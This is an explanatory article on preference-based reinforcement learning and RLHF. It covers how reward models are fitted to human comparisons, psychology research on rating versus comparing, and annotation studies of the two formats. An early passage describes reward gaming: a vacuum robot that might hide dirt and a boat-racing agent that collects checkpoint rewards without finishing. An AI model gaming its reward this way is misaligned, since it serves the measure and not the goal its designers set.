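# Preference-based reinforcement learning: why people compare better than they score, and what their comparisons cost

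## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent from people's judgments of which of two behaviours is better. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a number, and the agent learns by trial and error to make that number as large as it can. Usually a programmer writes the rule. Here, people compare examples of what the agent does, and a program works out a reward function that would explain their choices. Researchers first tried this on small control problems, then on video games and simulated robots. Since 2019 developers have applied it to language models, mostly under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI trained ChatGPT with it. The two terms overlap, but Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human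 Feedback*, treat RLHF as the wider category because it also includes corrections, written comments and single scores.

### Why the rule is hard to write

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates ordinary reinforcement learning with a thermostat that reads the room temperature and switches a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random, but over many episodes it learns to heat the room when it is cold, because doing so earns more reward. The whole goal fits in one line of code because the thermostat can measure what the occupant wants.

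Few goals are easy to write as a reward function for an interactive system, one that acts on or for a user over repeated exchanges, such as a robot, a recommender or a chatbot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to define "the egg is nicely scrambled" from those readings. A rough substitute is easy to write but often goes wrong. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no more dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reported a real failure of this type in a boat-racing game. By Anthropic's account, the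 game gave rewards at checkpoints along the course, and the agent collected them without finishing the race.

Even a designer who tries to reward the right things has to choose some numbers arbitrarily. If speed and comfort both matter, the designer has to decide in advance how much comfort to give up for a given gain in speed. In a cancer-treatment problem that Wirth and colleagues cite, the patient's death should have an infinitely negative reward, but standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so someone has to choose a finite one. The agent's behaviour can be very sensitive to these choices.

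One way around this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function from a demonstration of the task, but it requires someone who can perform it. Steering a simulated robot with many joints and a nonhuman body through a backflip is hard for anyone, though most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* compared a backflip reward learned from human judgments with one that took two hours to write by hand. The handwritten reward produced the less elegant flip.

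### What people can supply instead

A person could watch the agent and assign its reward moment by moment. Christiano and colleagues reject this for large problems because the agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would take too much human time. They instead collect human judgments on a small part of the behaviour and use them to train a reward model, a learned reward function that is usually a neural network. The reward model then scores the rest of the behaviour.

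The judgments come in a few forms. A *rating* gives a single item a grade or number on a fixed scale, such as four stars or 6 out of 7. A *comparison*, or pairwise preference, picks the better of two items. A *ranking* puts three or more items in order. A *query* is one question that the system asks a person, whatever its form. The literature uses these terms more loosely. For example, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) uses "rankings" for choices between two answers.

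Annotators can also be asked how strongly they prefer one item. Lambert describes forms on which they mark a point on a five- or eight-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The answer is still a comparison rather than a rating, because the number describes the pair and not either item alone.

In principle, ratings carry more information than comparisons. We can derive comparisons from ratings (a 5 beats a 4), but we can't recover ratings from comparisons alone. Statisticians call data ordinal if they show only which item is better, and cardinal if they also show by how much. Wirth and colleagues note that ratings carry this extra information, but add that it isn't clear people can provide it reliably, a doubt that is central to much of the subject.

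### The learning loop

Akrour et al. and Cheng et al. independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Wilson et al. (2012) then built a method based on comparing pairs of short stretches of behaviour, though in their experiments a statistical model made the comparisons instead of people. Christiano et al. adopted this form of comparison and replaced the earlier systems' hand-coded features with deep neural networks, which let the method handle Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

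Their system starts with two untrained networks: a policy, which turns what the agent observes into an action, and a reward model, which turns an observation and an action into a number. As the agent acts in its environment, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of the predicted rewards. The agent never receives the game's true score, and the researchers blanked out the score display in the Atari games.

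The system cuts *segments* of one to two seconds from the recorded behaviour and shows a person two of them as video clips. The person can choose the left clip or the right one, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The researchers told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. They also gave contractors a short guide for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were to check first whether its centre moved to the right and to use height only as a tiebreaker. The contractors' choices in these experiments therefore partly reflected the researchers' own preferences.

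The system discards "can't tell" answers and stores every other answer in a database with its two segments and a pair of weights. A clear choice puts all the weight on the chosen segment, and a tie puts half on each. The reward model then trains on all the answers stored so far, using the formula below. The agent trains on the updated reward model, and the system draws new pairs from the agent's changed behaviour.

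These processes run at the same time, so the agent does not stop to wait for a person. The system requests comparisons most often at the start and less often as training goes on. In the standard set-up, it trains three reward models on different samples of the answers, compares their predictions on ten times as many pairs as it needs, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions differ most. This is a simple form of active query selection, and Christiano and colleagues call their version crude.

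Drawing new pairs throughout training is important. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model was trained only on clumsy early play and captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly.

With a chatbot, people compare whole answers to a user's prompt instead of video segments, and one prompt with one answer makes up the entire episode. Collecting comparisons and training the model can also alternate much less often. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, allows for repeated rounds of both, but most of its comparisons were of answers from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

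### From choices to rewards

The step that needs mathematics is the one from "she chose the left clip" to a number for each clip. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of segment A, and R_B the same sum for segment B. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

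The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance that A is preferred is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's reward increases relative to the other. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the answers. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. With w_A and w_B for the weights in the database, the loss for one comparison is

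$$L=-\big[\,w_A\log P(A \succ B)+w_B\log P(B \succ A)\,\big]$$

and the training procedure makes the total over all comparisons as small as possible.

If segments A and B have predicted rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, the model gives A a 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62, chance of being chosen and B a 0.38 chance. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the segment the person picks, so it is about 0.47 if they pick A and 0.97 if they pick B. If they pick B, the training procedure reduces the loss by lowering A's reward and raising B's, in proportion to the 0.62 probability the model gave A. Suppose for simplicity that the two rewards could be adjusted independently, with a step size of 0.1. A's reward would fall from 1.0 to about 0.94 and B's would rise from 0.5 to about 0.56. The predicted chance of choosing B would rise from 0.38 to 0.41, so the model would still favor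 A. If the person had picked A instead, A's reward would have risen and B's fallen by a smaller amount, in proportion to 0.38. A tie would have moved the two rewards closer together.

In a real network, the rewards for different steps cannot change independently. Each comparison pushes the rewards for every step in a segment equally, because the person judged the clip as a whole. The network needs many comparisons to learn which moments led the person to prefer a clip.

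People also press the wrong key sometimes. Without a correction for this, choosing the option whose predicted reward is 10 lower produces a loss of about 10, so a single mistake could change the model sharply. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Every choice then has a predicted probability of at least 5%, which limits the loss from any single answer to about 3.

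This method is still used. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) calls it the standard pipeline and uses the same formula and loss to fit a separate reward function for each user. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains the reward model for a large language model on human choices with the Bradley–Terry objective.

### What the formula leaves open

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both rewards in the example leaves the difference at 0.5 and the predicted chance at 0.62. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether a behaviour is good in absolute terms, since both clips may be bad. Developers have to choose the zero point themselves. Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards to an average of zero, while *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* sets the zero so that answers written by human annotators score zero on average.

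Doubling both rewards in the example would raise the difference to 1.0 and the predicted chance to 0.73, so the formula does depend on the scale of the rewards. Each choice only ranks two options, so the size of the difference is estimated from how often people disagree or contradict themselves. The rewards are close together if six choices in ten favour A, and far apart if 99 in a hundred do. Some developers have tried to measure the difference more directly. Lambert reports that Meta trained Llama 2 with a margin in the loss that grew with the stated strength of the preference, then dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

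*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions. Preferences must be transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number must be enough to capture quality, and the answers must be independent, unaffected by who gave them. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

A reward function can also be learned from rankings in the same way. Ranking k items implies a comparison for every pair, or k(k−1)/2 comparisons in total, which is 6 for four items and 36 for nine. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* had annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time for this reason. However, these comparisons carry less information than the same number of separate judgments, because some of them follow from the others. For example, four items can be ordered in only 24 ways, while six independent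 choices have 64 possible outcomes. The InstructGPT team found that shuffling the comparisons into the data as unrelated examples made the reward model overfit, meaning that it learned the peculiarities of its training examples. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step prevented this.

### Fitting a reward model to ratings

Ratings need no model of choice. Bansal and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 7 for each answer, rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and trained a network by regression, which means making its output match the score directly. If f is the network's raw output for an item, σ the logistic function and a the rescaled rating, the loss is

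$$L=\big(\sigma(f)-a\big)^2$$

Suppose the raw output is again 1.0, so that σ(f) is about 0.73, and a person rates the item 6 out of 7, which rescales linearly to 5/6, or about 0.83. The loss depends on this item alone and is about 0.01, so training raises the output slightly. Adding 100 to every output would ruin the fit, because the model would predict the top rating for everything. Regression on ratings therefore fixes the overall level of the outputs, which comparisons leave undetermined, and a rating can show that two answers are both bad.

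The drawback of regression on scores is that a given score must represent the same quality regardless of who gives it or when. If one annotator gives 6 where another gives 4 for the same quality, or if one person grows stricter during the afternoon, the regression treats the shift as a difference between the items. In a comparison, a shift that affects both items equally cancels out.

The formulas don't show whether fitting to comparisons or regression on scores gives the better reward model, and early tests gave conflicting results. Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that computed its answers from the true reward. Fitting to comparisons worked much better than regression on the simulated robots, where the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*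 (2025) trained both kinds of reward model on human annotations of the same set of language-model answers, and regression did much better. The comparison data left out pairs that annotators could not tell apart, so the two training sets were not quite equivalent.

### The two claims

The case for comparisons rests on the claim that people compare better than they score. Christiano and colleagues gave this as their main reason for the design, writing that they had found consistent comparisons much easier to obtain than consistent scores, but they published no measurement of it. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), on the evaluation of dialogue systems, offers the explanation that judges must hold one standard steady across all items when they rate, but not when they choose between two. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), however, holds that ratings can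 be cheaper and easier to give, and that comparisons are worth using when the items are close in quality.

The main argument against comparisons is that collecting them from people does not scale. A thousand items need a thousand ratings but form 499,500 pairs, and although a reward model does not have to see every pair, somebody must decide which ones to ask about. The answers also become outdated, because an agent that has improved behaves in ways nobody has judged yet. Lambert puts the cost of doing this well for a language model at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. Christiano and colleagues, working on games with non-expert labellers, had thought the problem nearly solved because they estimated that human labour already cost about as much as the computing.

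## Psychology experiments on recognising and telling apart

The oldest evidence that people compare better than they score comes from experiments with tones, lines and salt solutions. In an absolute identification task, the experimenter numbers a set of items that differ in only one respect, such as ten tones in order of rising pitch. The participant hears the tones one at a time, in random order, and tries to give the number of each. The experimenter usually then gives the correct number. The task resembles rating, except that each item has a right answer.

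*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) made the results famous. In one experiment that Miller described, Irwin Pollack asked listeners to identify tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. Someone who can identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another still can't identify all ten in a single series.

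### How few labels people can use

Psychologists measure performance on this task in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities, so labelling four equally likely tones without error conveys two bits, and labelling eight conveys three. As the experimenter adds tones, the information in the listener's answers rises and then levels off, at about 2.3 bits for pitch. Raising 2 to the number of bits gives the equivalent number of categories, and 2^2.3 is about 4.9. Even with larger sets, then, the answers carry about as much information as perfect labelling of five tones.

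Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, collected such limits from about half a century of experiments. These are some of them, with the conversion added:

| What participants identified | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Saltiness or sweetness of a solution | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Loudness of a tone | 1.9–2.2 | 3.7–4.6 |
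| Pitch of a tone | 1.6–2.3 | 3.0–4.9 |
| Length of a line | 2.4–3.0 | 5.3–8.0 |
| Hue | 3.1–3.5 | 8.6–11.3 |
| Position of a mark on a scale | 3.2–3.9 | 9.2–14.9 |

The estimates depend somewhat on the method of calculation. Miller put Pollack's limit for pitch at 2.5 bits, or about six tones, while Stewart and colleagues list 2.3 bits. Musicians with absolute pitch are an exception. They can identify 50 or 60 pitches, which Miller admitted he could not explain.

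Listeners misidentify tones even when they can easily tell them apart. In one of Stewart and colleagues' experiments, each of ten tones was 25% higher in frequency than the one below, which is the musical interval from C up to E. Almost anyone can hear that difference when the two notes are played one after the other. Yet the participants' answers carried only 1.41 bits of information on average, equivalent to identifying fewer than three tones perfectly. Once people can tell neighbouring items apart, wider spacing helps little, and long practice usually helps little too. Stewart and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants identified two neighbouring items almost perfectly when the set contained only those two, but did considerably worse on the same two within a larger set.

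A finer answer scale does not raise the limit either. Miller describes an experiment in which participants judged the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could use only the values that occurred. Both groups' answers carried about the same amount of information. Miller thought the limit for pitch gave some support to psychologists' habit of using seven-point rating scales. If the same holds for ratings of quality, asking annotators for a mark out of 100 will not provide much more information than a coarser scale would.

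### How earlier items pull each answer

Each answer is biased towards the item just before it, so a listener who hears tone 5 straight after tone 9 tends to give too high a number. Answers are also biased away from items further back, though more weakly. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong effects of this sort. In their first experiment, 100 of the 119 participants showed both biases, along with the usual advantage for items at the two ends of the range.

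The drift gets worse when the item is hard to perceive. When experimenters showed lines more dimly and briefly, participants' answers moved further towards the previous line. Answers also drift towards the previous item when people estimate magnitudes with numbers, a task closer to an annotator's scoring than picking labels is. An annotator working through a batch of video clips may therefore give a mediocre clip a higher score if it follows an excellent one.

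When the same tone came twice in a row in Stewart and colleagues' sets of ten, participants labelled the second one correctly more than 98% of the time. In an earlier experiment that Stewart and colleagues discuss, a single different tone in between lowered accuracy considerably. People can place an item accurately if they have just heard a suitable reference and been told its number, but they don't retain the reference for long.

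### Why a side-by-side comparison can help

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) modelled how people compare things when their judgments fluctuate. A person's impression of how good a specimen of handwriting is varies from one look to the next. Thurstone defined the scale of excellence so that the impressions of any one specimen follow a normal distribution. The person prefers specimen A to specimen B whenever their impression of A is higher at that moment.

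Let S_A and S_B be the typical impressions of the two specimens, σ_A and σ_B the standard deviations of those impressions, and r the correlation between their fluctuations within the same judgment. Let x be the point on a standard bell curve that corresponds to the share of judgments in favour of A, so that x is 0 if A wins half the time and about 0.71 if A wins 76% of the time. Thurstone's law is then

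$$S_A-S_B=x\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, both standard deviations equal 1 and r is zero. The square root is then about 1.41, and a specimen chosen over another 76% of the time lies one unit above it. The Bradley–Terry model works the same way but uses the logistic curve instead of the normal one.

The correlation r is the term that distinguishes comparing from rating. Thurstone gave the example of a judge in a "generous and tolerant" mood, who sees both specimens as a little better than usual. Because the mood shifts both impressions in the same direction, it does not change which one is higher. We can use r to work out how much a side-by-side comparison should help.

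Suppose that a rating X is the item's true value S, plus noise e that is specific to that one impression, plus the person's general standard c, which drifts between occasions. If the person rates A on one occasion and B on another, the difference between the two ratings is

$$X_A-X_B=(S_A-S_B)+(e_A-e_B)+(c_1-c_2)$$

When the person sees the two items side by side, c_1 and c_2 are the same and the last bracket disappears. Let d be the true gap, σ the standard deviation of the noise and τ that of the drift, with all the errors independent and normal. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chances of putting the two items in the wrong order are

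$$P_{\text{ratings}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-d}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+2\tau^2}}\right)\qquad P_{\text{comparison}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-d}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}}\right)$$

If the gap, noise and drift are all 1, the denominator for the two ratings is √4, or 2, and the chance of a wrong ordering is Φ(−0.5), about 31%. For the comparison, the denominator is √2 and the chance is Φ(−0.71), about 24%. Without drift, the two methods do equally well. As drift increases, the comparison's error rate stays at 24%, while the ratings give the wrong order 26% of the time with a drift of 0.5 and 38% with a drift of 2.

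Comparing two items removes the drift but not the noise, so it hardly helps with near-ties. If the gap is 0.2 instead of 1, with noise and drift of 1 as before, ratings produce the wrong order 46% of the time and comparisons 44%. In this model, scoring two items together works as well as comparing them if the scale is fine enough to separate them, because the person applies the same standard to both and the drift cancels. If the drift is a fixed difference between strict and lenient annotators, a developer can remove much of it by subtracting each annotator's average score, provided that the annotators see similar items.

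Comparing may also introduce its own error. Thurstone pointed out that an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse, which makes r negative. For complex specimens such as handwriting and children's drawings, he expected this contrast to be slight and thought it safe to set r to zero. But r also reflects any effect of the judge's mood on both impressions. If r is zero, rather than 0.5 as in the worked case above, mood does not shift the two impressions together, and a comparison orders the items no more reliably than two separate judgments with the same spread.

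Thurstone's law is a scaling model that converts the share of judgments each item wins into a position on a scale. Thurstone did not have people both rate and compare the same specimens to see which method worked better, though later writers sometimes cite the law as if he had. For example, Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026) write in *Comparative Separation* that the law established that people compare more reliably than they rate directly. They also cite studies of educational assessment, which are more relevant evidence.

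### The dispute over relative judgment

The drift towards the previous item suggests that people may never judge an item entirely on its own. Stewart and colleagues built their relative judgment model on this idea. They assume that a participant hears how far the present tone is from the last one and adds that difference to the last correct label, having no usable long-term memory of how high each numbered tone sounds. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds three steps higher, the participant answers 7.

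The model explains the sequence effects by assuming that earlier differences carry over into the present one. If tones 2, 8 and 5 are played in turn and a tenth of each difference carries over to the next, roughly the amount Stewart and colleagues estimated for a typical participant, the last step of −3 seems like −2.4 because a tenth of the previous step of +6 is added to it. The listener then adds −2.4 to 8 and gets 5.6 instead of 5, which is closer to the 8 and further from the 2, as the experiments found. The model also assumes that people have a limited capacity for turning differences into labels, which produces the ceiling of a few bits.

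To test the model, Stewart and colleagues gave participants a number one step off the correct label on 5% of trials. If people add a difference to the last label, this error should shift their next answer by a full step. The average shift was 0.57 of a step, perhaps because participants also relied on a memory of earlier tones. The shift occurred even when the false number matched a participant's own mistaken answer and so seemed to confirm it. That counts against the rival explanation that people recalibrate a lasting scale whenever they learn that they were wrong.

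Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that the model predicts low accuracy when a very large item follows a very small one, or the reverse, whereas participants do well in these cases. Stewart (2007) replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, fitting the model to the individual answers in four data sets instead of to averages. The model then predicted better accuracy after the largest jumps, though not by enough. Letting participants sometimes judge an item against the one two places back improved the fit. Stewart acknowledged that if people could refer to any earlier item, the model would include a long-term memory of magnitudes, so relative and absolute models may be two ends of a continuum.

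The same problem arose with unevenly spaced items, where the same difference in loudness can be a step of one label or two, depending on the starting point. Critics argued that relative judgment could not handle this. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, showed that it could if participants learned the difference between each pair of labels. Their model fitted the data about as well as its main rival, but absolute theorists regard this knowledge as just long-term memory.

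Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested the supposed mental step of judging an item against the one before it. They showed 16 students a series of lines drawn from a set of eight lengths, each 16% longer than the last, and asked how many sizes separated each line from the previous one. Guessing would give 12.5% correct. When the two lines were the same length, students correctly answered zero only 35% of the time, and for the larger jumps they did no better than chance. In a separate experiment, students labelled single lines and also matched a line to one of eight others on the same screen. They made similar errors in both tasks, so Guest and colleagues thought that people identify an item by checking it against a remembered set.

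Their result does not rule out the relative model. As Guest and colleagues concede, people may use differences without being able to report them. Their students also learned only the size of each jump after answering, not the line's place in the set. The 35% is far below the 98% that Stewart and colleagues found for repeated tones, so part of the difficulty probably came from the unfamiliar question. Guest and colleagues judged that there was slightly more evidence against relative judgment than for it, but called the matter contentious.

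For preference learning, the dispute bears on whether annotators should report how strongly they prefer one item. If Stewart and colleagues are right, people perceive differences directly, so it is natural to ask how large a difference is. The answers should still be coarse, because an earlier relative model by Donald Laming, which Stewart and colleagues discuss, allows only five grades, from "much less than" to "much more than". If Guest and colleagues are right, the reported size could be mostly noise, at least when one item is no longer visible. They never asked their students simply which of two lines was longer, so their finding does not count against plain comparisons.

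### When comparing changes the preference

Thurstone's model gives each item a single value on the scale, but the psychologist Christopher Hsee found that people sometimes value an item differently when they see it alone than when they see it beside another. *The evaluability hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) compares joint evaluation, in which people see the options together, with separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one.

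In one study, Hsee described two second-hand music dictionaries, both published in 1993. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. The website Read the Sequences gives the average prices that people were willing to pay:

| | Dictionary A (10,000 entries, like new) | Dictionary B (20,000 entries, torn cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
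| Each person saw both | $19 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little effect on the price until they see another dictionary with half as many. A torn cover is obviously bad even without a comparison. Hsee (1998) found the same reversal with dinnerware. People who saw only one set judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, although the larger set included the same 24. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Hsee, Loewenstein, Blount and Bazerman (1999) review many such studies and explain the reversals in the same way.

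On average, ratings and comparisons gave opposite preferences, so random drift can't account for these results. If ratings were only noisier than comparisons, averaging enough of them would bring the two methods into agreement. The people who compared gave weight to an attribute that the people who rated had largely ignored.

Comparison seems to give the more sensible answer with the dictionaries and the dinnerware, but it may not always do so. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people often choose between options side by side but then experience only the one they chose, so they give too much weight to differences they will never notice later. A chatbot's user normally reads only one answer, so an annotator who sees two may choose between them on a small difference in length or tone that would not matter to the user.

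### From tones to judgments of quality

The tones in these experiments differed in only one respect, but robot movements and chatbot answers differ in many. Miller stressed that the limit of about seven applies to single dimensions. People can identify about 24 positions of a dot in a square (4.6 bits) and recognise hundreds of faces. When tones varied in six ways at once and listeners rated each dimension separately, their answers carried 7.2 bits, equivalent to about 150 categories, but only 1.2 bits per dimension, or between two and three grades. An annotator giving an overall quality score must combine many dimensions into one number, and the experiments don't show whether the limit for such scores is closer to the one for single tones or the one for faces.

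People are also unusually better at telling tones apart than at labelling them, because experimenters space the tones so that nobody confuses two neighbours. Two chatbot answers can be so close in quality that people disagree about which is better or change their minds, and the calculation above suggests that comparing helps little in such cases. When one answer is good and the other is terrible, a scale with only five usable grades is enough to separate them.

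A quality score usually has no right answer that an experimenter could use to correct the annotator. In most identification experiments, participants learn the true label after every trial, and the relative judgment model depends on that feedback. Without it, an annotator's standard may drift further than a participant's. Researchers could measure how far it drifts on real tasks by having people score and compare the same items.

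## Annotation experiments that score and compare the same items

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran this kind of test in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers. Some workers, picked at random, answered every question with a number. The others saw the same questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer. In one task, the first group estimated what fraction of a box a circle filled, and the second group chose which of two circles filled more of its box.

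### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In four other tasks with right answers, workers judged people's ages from photographs, the distances between pairs of American cities, the pitch of piano notes and the number of misspelled words in a paragraph. The last two tasks asked for opinions on how good a product's taglines were and how relevant some images were to a search for "Internet". Each worker earned 20 cents and did only one version of a task.

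To compare the two formats, the researchers converted the numbers into choices. A worker who guessed 40 for one face and 35 for the next counted as having chosen the first as older. Two equal numbers counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no right answer, so the "error" for those tasks is how often workers' choices contradicted each other.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
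|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than scoring on all seven tasks, but the size of the advantage varied widely. The two tasks that asked for opinions are the closest to judging chatbot answers, and on those the gap was only two points for taglines and five for search results.

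The largest gap, for city distances, calls for some caution. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) later tested whether the direct choices and the converted numbers followed the same pattern, using every task except the circles. Over the six tasks together, it found a difference that chance would produce only about three times in a thousand. When the tasks were tested one at a time, only the ages differed significantly, and the city distances showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.75). The test ignores the true distances and examines each pair separately, so it can miss a small difference spread over many pairs. Even so, it ought to detect a jump from 17% to 46% in about 400 answers per group.

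### Why converted ratings differ from direct comparisons

Anyone can convert ratings into comparisons, so it seems that asking for ratings can never be worse than asking for comparisons. The formal version of this argument is the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that no calculation on data can add information about what the data describe.

The theorem concerns two ways of using the same set of answers, but here each group of workers gave its own set. If people compared circles by silently estimating both areas and reporting the larger, their choices would be wrong about as often as choices computed from written estimates, but they were wrong only a third as often. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare items by first scoring each one.

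Differences between strict and lenient workers can't explain the result, because each converted choice uses two numbers from the same worker. The extra error has to arise within each worker's answers. A worker's standard may drift between questions, or expressing an impression in miles or years may add noise.

Pay could also have affected the results. At the median times, the 20 cents for counting spelling mistakes came to about $1.37 an hour, while comparing the paragraphs paid $5.00 an hour, so workers who had to give numbers had more reason to hurry.

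### Time per answer

The times in the table are for a worker's whole task, and the comparison group had fewer questions to answer. Rastogi and colleagues list the number of items and responses in each task. For the 10 photographs, there were 225 direct choices and 275 converted ones. That makes 500 choices from 100 workers, or five each, so five pairs used each photograph once. The totals for the other tasks also fit half as many pairs as items. (Spelling has 388 choices, four from each of 97 workers.) The circles are missing from their data, so they are left out here too.

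Dividing each median time by the number of questions gives rough times per answer, which include any time spent reading the instructions:

| Task | Pairs or numbers per worker | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per number | Seconds to order one pair using two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages from photographs | 5 or 10 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 14 |
| Distances between cities | 8 or 16 | 10.5 | 19.1 | 38 |
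| Pitch of piano notes | 5 or 10 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 27 |
| Relevance of search results | 10 or 20 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 19 |
| Quality of taglines | 5 or 10 | 50.2 | 34.2 | 68 |
| Spelling mistakes | 4 or 8 | 36.0 | 65.6 | 131 |

Whether comparing is quicker depends on whether time is measured per judgment or per pair ordered. Making one comparison took about as long as giving one number for ages and piano notes, and longer for search results and taglines. It was much quicker only for distances and spelling. But ordering a pair requires two numbers or one comparison, so comparing was 1.4 to 3.6 times as fast per pair on every task.

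That second measure favors comparisons because it uses each rating only once. Ten ratings put all 45 pairs in some order, at 7.6 seconds per pair for the taglines. Those 45 orderings are not independent, since one bad rating distorts nine of them. Still, ten ratings give a developer a rough ranking of ten items, whereas comparing five separate pairs leaves the other 40 undecided. Shah and colleagues could not estimate a common scale of ages from their comparisons because the pairs of photographs did not link all ten faces.

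The spelling times also support their view of how people compare. Counting the mistakes in one paragraph took about 66 seconds, while comparing two paragraphs took 36, so the comparison group is very unlikely to have counted the mistakes in both. They probably skimmed, which would explain why they were still wrong 40% of the time.

### Pooling several people's answers

A developer usually combines answers from several people, which might cancel the extra noise in the numbers. Shah and colleagues tested this on the three tasks where it was possible. They drew five workers at random from each group, estimated the true values from their answers, using Thurstone's model for the comparisons, and repeated this 100 times. They measured the squared error of the estimates and Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

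| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, numbers | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |

Comparisons gave the better order on all three tasks. On spelling, the numbers had a slightly smaller squared error, but the difference of 0.008 was much less than the variation between repetitions (a standard deviation of 0.12 for comparisons and 0.21 for numbers). The squared errors also depend on a scale that comparisons alone would not have given. Before measuring the errors, the researchers rescaled every set of estimates so that its highest value was 1 and its lowest was −1, like the true values.

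Shah and colleagues therefore advise collecting a small sample in both formats, on items with known answers, and using comparisons if they are sufficiently less noisy. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) later proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that, apart from constant factors, the error falls at the same rate in both formats as judgments accumulate, so a small sample can be enough to choose between them.

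### Experts judging paintings

Workers who earn 20 cents may behave differently from specialists, and in these experiments different people did the scoring and the comparing. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same 15 experts on Chinese painting do both. Their data set, PPAINT, has 150 paintings, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five experts judged the paintings in each category on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

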